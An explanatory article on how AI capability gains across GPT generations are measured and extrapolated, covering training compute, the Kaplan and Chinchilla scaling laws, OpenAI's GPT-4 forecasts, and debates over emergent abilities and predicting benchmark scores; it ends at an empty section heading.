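# From GPT-4 to its successors: how AI capability gains are extrapolated, and whether models will help build the next ones

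## What changed from one GPT generation to the next?

GPT, short for "generative pre-trained transformer", is a series of language models from the American company OpenAI. A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, and the chatbot ChatGPT runs on models from this series. The first GPT came out in 2018, GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Each was far more capable than the one before and took far more computing power to train. The method changed much less. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes its training as similar to GPT-2's, but with a larger model, a larger and more varied set of text, and a longer run. People who saw capability rise with computing power began to extend the pattern to future models.

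### How training works

A GPT model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion and GPT-3 had 175 billion, more than a hundred times as many, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network works on those. A GPT-3 token averages about 0.7 English words, so the 300 billion tokens used in its training come to roughly 200 billion words. Most came from a filtered copy of the public web, and the rest from books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to.

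Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The model runs through the text and, at each position, computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and computes a loss, which is higher the worse the prediction. It then works backwards through the network to find which way each parameter should move to lower the loss, and shifts them all slightly in those directions. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens. The model learns whatever helps to predict text, without anyone writing rules of grammar or arithmetic into it.

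Pretraining produces a model that continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. Post-training then makes the model useful, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs that score well. For GPT-4, the scores came from human judgements. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model before and after post-training on multiple-choice exam questions and finds the same average score. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. Until about September 2024, most language models used around a hundred times as much computing power in pretraining as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the inputs and results of AI development, and many of the figures in this field are its estimates.

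### Counting the computing power

The usual unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explain how to estimate the total. To process one token, the network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, costs about twice as much, so another four. That gives six operations for every parameter and every token:

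training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For GPT-3, the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10²³, because the exact number of parameters was slightly under 175 billion. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would take about ten years to do this many. The rule leaves out the attention operation, by which tokens influence each other, but that usually adds less than 10% in models of this kind. Some newer designs use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count.

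The rule needs two numbers that companies often no longer publish. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, data, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Outsiders then have to estimate compute from the hardware. The method in Epoch AI's *Estimation* is to multiply the number of chips by the training time and each chip's peak speed, then scale down, since large training runs typically reach only 30 to 50% of the peak. GPT-4's hardware and training time are known only from secondhand reports, and Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* labels the resulting estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP "low-precision".

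### A hundredfold per generation

Compute figures this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A hundredfold increase is two orders of magnitude, and a threefold increase is about half of one. Epoch estimates that compute grew by a little under two orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Step from the previous model |
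|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | about 4 × 10²¹ | |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | about 80-fold |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | not disclosed | about 2 × 10²⁵ | about 70-fold |

This is the source of the common statement that each whole-number GPT used about a hundred times the compute of the last. That is a fair round number, but only the middle row is firm. The GPT-2 figure is Epoch's, as cited by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, his June 2024 essay in Situational Awareness. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, instead assumes that GPT-2 trained on 28 billion tokens. Under the rule, that gives 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a sixteenth of Epoch's number, and makes the step to GPT-3 more than a thousandfold. The two estimates would agree if GPT-2 had trained on the same text about sixteen times. For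 GPT-4, Aschenbrenner gives a range of 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the step from GPT-3 between 25-fold and 130-fold.

The hundredfold steps also leave out the models released in between. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, came out between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and other companies were building large models too. Epoch AI noted two years later that GPT-4 was a tenfold increase over anything already available in March 2023. So a user who moved to GPT-4 from the best existing model felt a smaller jump than one who moved from GPT-3.

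### What the extra compute bought

GPT-2 could write a few plausible sentences, and with luck a paragraph. Aschenbrenner recalls that it had trouble counting to five and its summaries of articles barely beat three sentences picked at random from the text. It got 4% right on Natural Questions, a test of factual questions.

GPT-3 scored 14.6% on the same test when its prompt contained only an instruction, and 29.9% when the prompt also included worked examples. The gain from examples was surprising because, before GPT-3, getting a model to do a new task well generally meant training it further on thousands of cases. GPT-3 could often manage with ten to a hundred examples in its prompt and no change to its parameters, which GPT-2 mostly could not do.

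Such abilities arrived unevenly. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes on the same number of tokens and tested them on arithmetic. The largest, GPT-3, got every two-digit addition right, 80% of the three-digit ones and about a quarter of the four-digit ones. The next largest, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right about half the time and harder problems less than 10% of the time. Memory does not explain the result, because a search of the training data found fewer than 1% of the three-digit additions in the test. In another experiment, around 80 people per model tried to tell short machine-written news articles from real ones. They were right 86% of the time for a deliberately bad model and 52% of the time for GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-3 still failed at many tasks, such as spelling a word backwards, and it scored close to chance on a hard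 test of whether one sentence follows from another.

With GPT-4, exams designed for people became the natural way to measure progress. OpenAI compared it with GPT-3.5, so the differences below cover less than a full generation. On the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the score rose from around the 40th percentile to the 88th. On an advanced school calculus exam, it rose from 1 to 4 out of 5. Accuracy rose from 70.0% to 86.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and from 48.1% to 67.0% on a set of short programming tasks. But both models got 2 out of 5 in English literature and ranked below the 5th percentile in competitive programming.

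The most famous of these results is OpenAI's report that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10%, while GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10%. A reanalysis by Martinez, which *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises, corrected GPT-4's ranking by comparing its score with more representative groups. It placed GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people sitting the July exam and the 45th of qualified attorneys. On the written parts, it was at the 15th percentile of those attorneys. GPT-4 was still a large improvement over GPT-3.5, and the difference is noticeable without a benchmark.

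### The models after GPT-4

OpenAI has released many models since 2023, some of them small or specialised. The main ones are listed below, along with their closest competitors from Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini series.

- GPT-4.5, February 2025. Rivals: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro.
- GPT-5, August 2025. Rivals: Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- GPT-5.5, first half of 2026. Rivals: the later Claude Opus 4 models and the Gemini 3 series.
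- GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026. Nearest rival: Claude Fable 5.1.
- GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026. Nearest rival: Claude Fable 5.2.

The closest match to each Astra model came from Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* placed GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on its combined benchmark index in September, but not in software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same per token as Claude Fable 5.2 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*).

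In this list, unlike the earlier one, each whole number no longer stands for another hundredfold increase in training compute. OpenAI chooses version numbers to present its products, and no rule ties them to the size of a training run. GPT-4.5 was a serious attempt at a larger model. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes by the engineer Glenn Lockwood, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that its builders were "aiming for another 10x jump". Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had probably meant to call that model GPT-5. The model released as GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT to use less than its immediate predecessor. Under the old pattern, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum,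 describes GPT-5 as a product release made up of a family of models and a router that picks one of them for each request.

Outsiders can infer even less about compute from the 2026 names. "Astra" and "Sol" are product tiers, the former for demanding professional work and the latter for everyday use. GPT-6 Sol, 6.1 Sol and 6.2 Sol all sell at the same price. GPT-6.2 Astra came eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra and costs a fifth less. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the newer model does better on a test of professional workflows at under a third of the cost. OpenAI launched the whole-number model, GPT-6 Astra, with the grandest message. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes the company's president using that phrase at the launch. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's long-standing goal of systems that outperform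 people at most valuable work.

### What people inferred from the pattern

Aschenbrenner likened GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to a child in elementary school and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. The comparison is imperfect, as he acknowledged, because GPT-4 could write working code in a dozen languages yet miscount a list. His forecast relied more on the trend in compute than on this analogy. He combined the growth in computing power with the gains from better methods, which reduce the computing power needed for the same performance, and expected the total to grow another 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4. This would bring a second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* considered computing power alone and projected slower growth. With training compute growing about fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase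 takes a little over three years, and by 2030 a developer could probably train a model that exceeds GPT-4 in scale as much as GPT-4 exceeds GPT-2.

Forecasts like these assume that someone who knows how much compute a future model will use can predict, at least roughly, how good it will be. OpenAI had some evidence for this from GPT-4, because it had predicted parts of the model's performance using models trained with a thousandth of the compute or less.

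A separate claim is that AI models will speed up the development of later ones. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the example of a programming assistant that does 1% of the work of creating a new AI. Better ones might do 5%, then 50%, and a system able to do anything a person can would do all of it, faster than people and in millions of copies. Aschenbrenner combined the two claims. He used the trend in compute to argue that models able to do an AI researcher's job were plausible by 2027, and he expected progress to become self-reinforcing once they could automate AI research.

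## How was GPT-4's performance predicted before it was trained?

OpenAI predicted part of GPT-4's performance by training much smaller models with the same methods, fitting a curve to their results and extending it to GPT-4's compute. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it has to use scaling laws from cheaper models to settle the design beforehand.

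### Fitting a curve and extending it

Scaling laws describe a model's loss better than any other quantity. At each position in a text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers average this over text that the model has not trained on. A loss of 1.94 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 14% on (geometric) average, roughly as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. No model can reach a loss of zero, because most texts could continue in more than one way.

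A forecast takes four steps:

1. Train a series of small models with increasing amounts of compute.
2. Measure each model's loss on the same text, and plot it against compute with both axes logarithmic. On such axes, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so a step from 1 to 10 is as long as a step from 10 to 100.
3. Fit a curve. The points tend to lie close to a straight line, which is the mark of a power law: loss = k × compute^(−s). A fitting program finds the values of k and s that bring the line closest to the points. If the loss has a floor, the program fits that too, and the curve gradually flattens towards it.
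4. Put the planned model's compute into the formula.

The exponent s sets how fast the loss falls. With an exponent of 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.89.

### Kaplan's laws

In January 2020, a few months before GPT-3, OpenAI published the work that made this method standard. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss fell as a power law in each of three quantities when the other two were plentiful: parameters (with an exponent of 0.076), tokens (0.095) and compute (0.050). Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. At that rate, halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out. Despite the small exponents, the trends were influential because they held over many orders of magnitude.

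Kaplan and colleagues found that varying the ratio of a network's width to its depth 40-fold had only a slight effect on the loss. If shape had mattered more, a small model would be a poor guide to a large one, since the two never have quite the same design.

The same experiments suggested how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73. With ten times the compute, the best model would be more than five times as large but trained on less than twice as many tokens. Large models learned more from each token, so it seemed best to build a very large one and stop training early. This finding influenced the size of GPT-3, which had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, and of several later models.

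### Chinchilla

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). The team, at the AI laboratory DeepMind, trained over 400 models ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, it fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of various sizes on each. Within a budget, the loss first falls as model size increases, because larger models can represent more of the patterns in the text. It then rises, because the budget runs out before the largest models have trained on enough text. The best size for that budget is the one with the lowest loss.

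The best model size grew roughly as the square root of the compute budget. Two other ways of analysing the data gave similar exponents, 0.50 and 0.46, compared with 0.49 for the valleys. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow in about equal proportion, so ten times the compute means about three times as much of each. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, but a model of its size should have been trained on around 4 trillion.

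DeepMind then tested the advice. It already had Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. It used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam questions against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. Some of the gain came from an improved training algorithm. But in a smaller trial with matched settings, a 2.8-billion-parameter model also beat a 4.7-billion-parameter one sized according to Kaplan's law.

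The rule minimises the loss for a given training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that small models are cheaper to run, so many later models are smaller and train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so the short runs ended before the rate had come down.

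Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this with over 900 training runs. They first reproduced Kaplan's result, with an exponent of about 0.84 on one dataset (Kaplan's figure was 0.88 before an adjustment brought it to 0.73), then made corrections one at a time. Counting the compute used by the network's last layer brought the exponent down to 0.71. Shortening the warm-up, an opening phase with a low learning rate that was too long for small models, brought it to 0.60. Matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run, which was DeepMind's explanation for the disagreement, made little difference. Once they tuned the batch size and learning rate for each model size, the exponent reached 0.50, in agreement with DeepMind's law, even without lowering the learning rate during training.

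*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the disagreement to how the teams counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the part of the network that turns tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a tiny model but almost none of a huge one. Pearce and Song took Chinchilla's law, applied Kaplan's way of counting to models of Kaplan's sizes, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. The relationship is not a true power law at that scale, but a straight line fits it well. Kaplan's advice therefore came from a close fit to small models, and it misled developers about large ones for two years.

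### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula that gives the loss L for any number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training data.

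For Chinchilla, N is 70 billion and D is 1.4 trillion. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. Raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 gives about 2,520, so the data term is 0.163. Adding these two terms to the floor gives a loss of about 1.94. The table shows the same calculation for Gopher and two larger models.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Size term | Data term | Loss |
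|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Both inputs × 10 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| Both inputs × 100 | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Gopher's data term is almost five times its size term, which is why Chinchilla, a smaller model trained on more data, did better. Each row below Chinchilla uses 100 times the compute of the row above it, and the part of the loss above the floor roughly halves each time, from 0.247 to 0.124 and then 0.062.

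The published constants turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the fit using data for 240 training runs, which they recovered from the positions and colours of the points in one of DeepMind's charts. Their best fit was E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that the results differed because their own fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values. DeepMind's paper also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which increased the error.

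The original constants had shown signs of error. They imply that about 70 tokens per parameter is best, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20. Their stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected constants agree with the 20-token rule, so the practical advice did not change.

With the new constants (unrounded), the worked example gives a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for the model with 100 times the compute. The part of the loss above the floor now falls by more than half, but it starts out smaller. The two estimates of the floor differ by 0.12, which is as much as the hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss in the original example.

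### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss using a power law in compute alone, with a floor below which the loss could not fall. It fitted the law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's total, the largest of these models used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, around half as much as GPT-2. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the forecast shortly after the run started, without looking at partial results, and described the match with the final loss as highly accurate. It gave no figure for the error, and its chart shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders cannot check the fit.

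The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short Python functions and a program checks whether they work. For each problem, OpenAI took the logarithm of the pass rate (the share of the model's attempts that succeed), then averaged over problems. The negative of this average fell as a power law in compute. Logarithms help because small models fail most of the time. An improvement from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 barely changes a percentage score but is a large step on a logarithmic scale.

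The method does not work on a problem that a small model never solves, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Before training ended, it registered forecasts based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The one chart it published covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

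OpenAI published no advance forecasts for the bar exam or the other human exams, and it warned that some abilities remain hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest that collected cases where larger models do worse. The model reads about a bet and how it turned out, and has to judge whether taking the bet was the right decision. The answer depends on the odds, but the outcome misled larger models more often. GPT-4 reversed this trend, so anyone extrapolating from earlier models would have wrongly expected it to do even worse.

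### What a lower loss costs

Under a power law with a small exponent, each further reduction in loss requires much more compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) calculates how much more for Kaplan's compute law. With an exponent of 0.05, or one twentieth, halving the loss requires doubling the compute 20 times, which multiplies it by about a million.

The figure looks less extreme when the formula includes a floor. Kaplan's compute law had none, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows that leaving it out makes the fitted exponent much too small. In Chinchilla's formula, halving the loss above the floor takes about 90 times the compute with the original constants and about 50 times with the corrected ones. The loss above the floor is also a better measure than the total loss because, as Kaplan and colleagues pointed out, adding random tokens to every test passage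 would raise a model's total loss by a constant amount without making the model any worse. The hundredfold step in the worked example lowers the total loss by only 6%.

On either measure, the gains shrink as compute grows. The first hundredfold increase in compute in the table lowers the loss by 0.12, and the second lowers it by 0.06. If a training run cost $10 million, the next two hundredfold increases would raise the cost to $1 billion and then $100 billion at the same price per operation. Forethought describes this as poor but predictable scaling.

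Forethought also explains why developers carried on regardless. In 2020, even the largest training runs were cheap for a big company, so developers had room to spend thousands of times more. A model's revenue may also rise much faster than its prediction loss falls.

### Why a good fit is no guarantee

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their scaling laws could not all hold indefinitely. Under their compute law, training data grows slowly as compute increases, and at some point the predicted loss falls below the minimum their data law allows for that amount of data. They estimated that this would happen at about 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the laws to break down there or earlier. GPT-4 was trained with about 20 times that much compute. The Chinchilla paper's recommendation to increase data faster removed much of the conflict.

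Hoffmann and colleagues also found a bend in their data, since lines fitted separately to the smallest, middle and largest runs had different slopes. They assumed a straight power law anyway, but noted that the best models for large compute budgets might be even smaller than the law predicts. Their runs also used less than one full pass through the training text, so the law does not cover a developer who runs out of new text and has to repeat it.

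More generally, different curves can fit the same points. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted Chinchilla's formula to four published sets of training runs in the standard way. They then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Part of this spread came from imperfect fitting, but in an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

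This can happen because, over a limited range, a curve with a high floor and a steep slope looks much like one with a low floor and a shallow slope. The two separate only further out, where the forecaster has no data. OpenAI extended its curve by a factor of much more than 300. Its forecast was somewhat less exposed to this error because its law had three constants to fit instead of five and all its models followed one recipe. Still, the GPT-4 forecast was a single success, and OpenAI itself reported it.

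### Tests and explanations since GPT-4

In 2026, the developers of the Delphi models ran a more open test, publishing their training recipe, data and forecasts. They fitted a scaling law to runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, then forecast the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model trained with 300 times as much compute. The forecast, which they registered in advance, was within 0.2% of the result, according to Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*. The largest Delphi run used about a third of GPT-3's compute, so the result confirms the method but not how the largest models behave.

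The accuracy of the forecasts depended heavily on the choice of formula. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts for Delphi's seven largest runs. The team's own missed by 0.018 on average, while a plain Chinchilla formula fitted to the smaller runs missed by 0.149. A hundredfold increase in compute made a difference of 0.12 in the worked example. Other researchers have proposed replacements for the Chinchilla formula. The one in *Skaling* (2026) combines it with Kaplan's. On one full set of runs, its error for models larger than those in the fit was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, but it was hardly better on the most distant forecasts.

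A theory of why loss follows a power law might show how far the trend can go, but researchers disagree about the cause. The most common explanation is that patterns in language also have frequencies that follow a power law, with some very common and many more rare. If a model learns the common ones first, each further gain takes more training than the last. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, used a version of this idea to calculate how fast loss should fall with more data. They needed only two measurements: how quickly the link between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the model sees more of the preceding text. The results closely matched real training runs on two sets of text, though only for small models.

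A rival explanation attributes the power law to the network itself. A language model's last step, called softmax, turns scores into probabilities. The model needs very large scores to be nearly certain of one token, and the training signal that increases them weakens as it approaches certainty. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) finds in small artificial models that this alone produces a power law with an exponent of one third, whatever the data. Besiroglu and colleagues' exponent for data, 0.37, is fairly close to one third.

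Whether the exponents depend on the data affects how much compute developers need to lower the loss. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that the exponents are fixed and that better data or network designs change only the other constants. Each improvement could then save developers a certain proportion of their compute, but every further halving of the loss above the floor would still multiply the compute required by the same factor as before. If the exponents do depend on the data, developers might also be able to reduce that factor by choosing different text.

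## Can a forecast of loss be turned into a forecast of abilities?

It sometimes can, but test scores are much harder to forecast than loss. Delphi's developers forecast the loss of their largest model to within 0.2%. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues fitted a standard curve to the smaller Delphi models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Although the fit included models with a tenth of the largest one's compute, the largest model solved 25.9% of the problems, 12 percentage points more than the curve predicted.

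### What the loss leaves out

Most of the tokens that count towards a model's loss have little to do with any one skill. Few sentences on the web end in the answer to a sum, so a model could become much better at arithmetic with hardly any change in its loss. Two models can also have the same loss if one is better at predicting code and the other at predicting novels. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with identical pretraining loss differed substantially in their performance on tasks.

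A forecaster who knows a future model's loss still needs to know how loss relates to the score on a particular test. As loss has fallen, scores on some tests have stayed flat and then jumped.

### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As compute increases, scores on tests of such an ability stay near chance, sometimes for several orders of magnitude, and then rise sharply. Someone who had only the near-chance scores would have no reason to expect the rise.

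One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they were trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10²³. On the MMLU exam questions, models trained with around 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. Some techniques also helped only large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering, for example, improved its results only above about 10²³ FLOP.

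The flat part of a performance curve can be misleading. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues suspected that its design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with a similar design and about eight times the compute.

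Better training data can lower these thresholds by giving a smaller model the same ability. But if abilities do appear at thresholds, a developer could train a model with a dangerous skill after seeing no sign of it in any smaller one.

### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p. The model then gets all ten right with probability p¹⁰.

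| Chance of getting one step right | Loss per step | Average steps right out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 9.9 | 90% |

Suppose a problem takes ten independent steps, and a model has probability p of getting each one right. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 adds only one and a half correct steps on average, but it raises the score from about 11% to 60% if only a perfect answer counts. The size of the test matters too. A model with a 50% chance at each step would solve about one problem in a thousand, so on a test of 100 problems it would usually score zero and appear to have no ability.

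Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens of each answer were wrong, the jump became a steady improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but used many more problems, even the small models scored above chance. They also looked at claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks for language models. More than 92% of the claims relied on one of two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They even created a jump on purpose by training image classifiers that improved smoothly, then counting a success only when a classifier got several images in a row right.

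### What the scoring argument leaves unexplained

The jumps still matter, because a program with one wrong line may not run, and partial credit does not make it useful. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) reports Wei's view that for abilities like arithmetic, only the right answer matters. It also quotes the computer scientist Tianshi Li, who points out that the paper gives no way to predict when a score will jump, or on which measure. To use the formula above, a forecaster would need to know the larger model's p and the number of steps. Nobody knows how many steps writing a good program takes, and Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge that real errors are not independent.

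It is also unclear whether better scoring removes all the jumps. Wei and colleagues noted that several of their examples were multiple-choice questions, which have no intermediate steps to give credit for. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that marking a choice right or wrong is also all-or-nothing. When they rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which depends on the probability the model gives to each option, the jumps vanished. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on MMLU and a similar test called C-Eval, the Brier score, like accuracy, improved only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain threshold. The 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues says only that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and does not rule out real ones.

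Accuracy can be hard to predict even from a smooth measure. The same three researchers, working with others, found that the wrong options in multiple-choice questions were a large part of the difficulty (*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, with the rest spread over text that is not among the options. It picks the right answer. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%, so it gets the question wrong even though its loss on the right answer is lower.

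Researchers tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On one set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer was strongly correlated with compute for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the right answer with the other options, that share fell to about 40%. It was no higher with the Brier score, and lower when answers were marked right or wrong. A forecaster would therefore have to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well.

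### From compute to loss to score

The most common way to forecast a test score has two steps. The forecaster first fits a scaling law that predicts loss from compute, often using the loss on the test's correct answers instead of on general text. A second curve then converts loss into accuracy. This curve is usually S-shaped because scores start near chance, rise, and level off near the maximum. To forecast a larger model's score, the forecaster puts the model's compute into the first curve and the resulting loss into the second.

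*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), for example, fitted both curves separately for 17 tasks, averaged the predicted scores and scaled the average to match a broader combined score called CORE. It predicted a score of 0.384 for a model trained with 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which had been left out of every fit. The model scored 0.387.

Scores on individual tasks are often much less predictable than such averages. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Scores improved smoothly as the loss fell on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to extrapolate.

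The trend could also depend on details of the experiment. On one reading-comprehension test, switching the text used to measure loss from web pages to computer code reversed which of two sets of training data looked better. A test of common-sense questions gave a clean trend in one study and an erratic one in another, although both trained their models on the same text. Some of the disorder came from the experiments rather than the models. For example, a set of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but showed one in a study with a wider range. So the 39% may rise with better measurement, but a forecaster cannot assume that a new task will follow a smooth curve.

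*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that runs of different sizes and training strategies all fall on one curve relating loss to performance. This conflicts with Lourie and colleagues less than it seems to, because the accuracy curve was an average over five tasks, which smooths out their differences. Also, for harder tests such as GSM8K, the researchers measured how well each model predicted a correct answer they supplied, which is easier than producing one.

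### Comparing models from many developers

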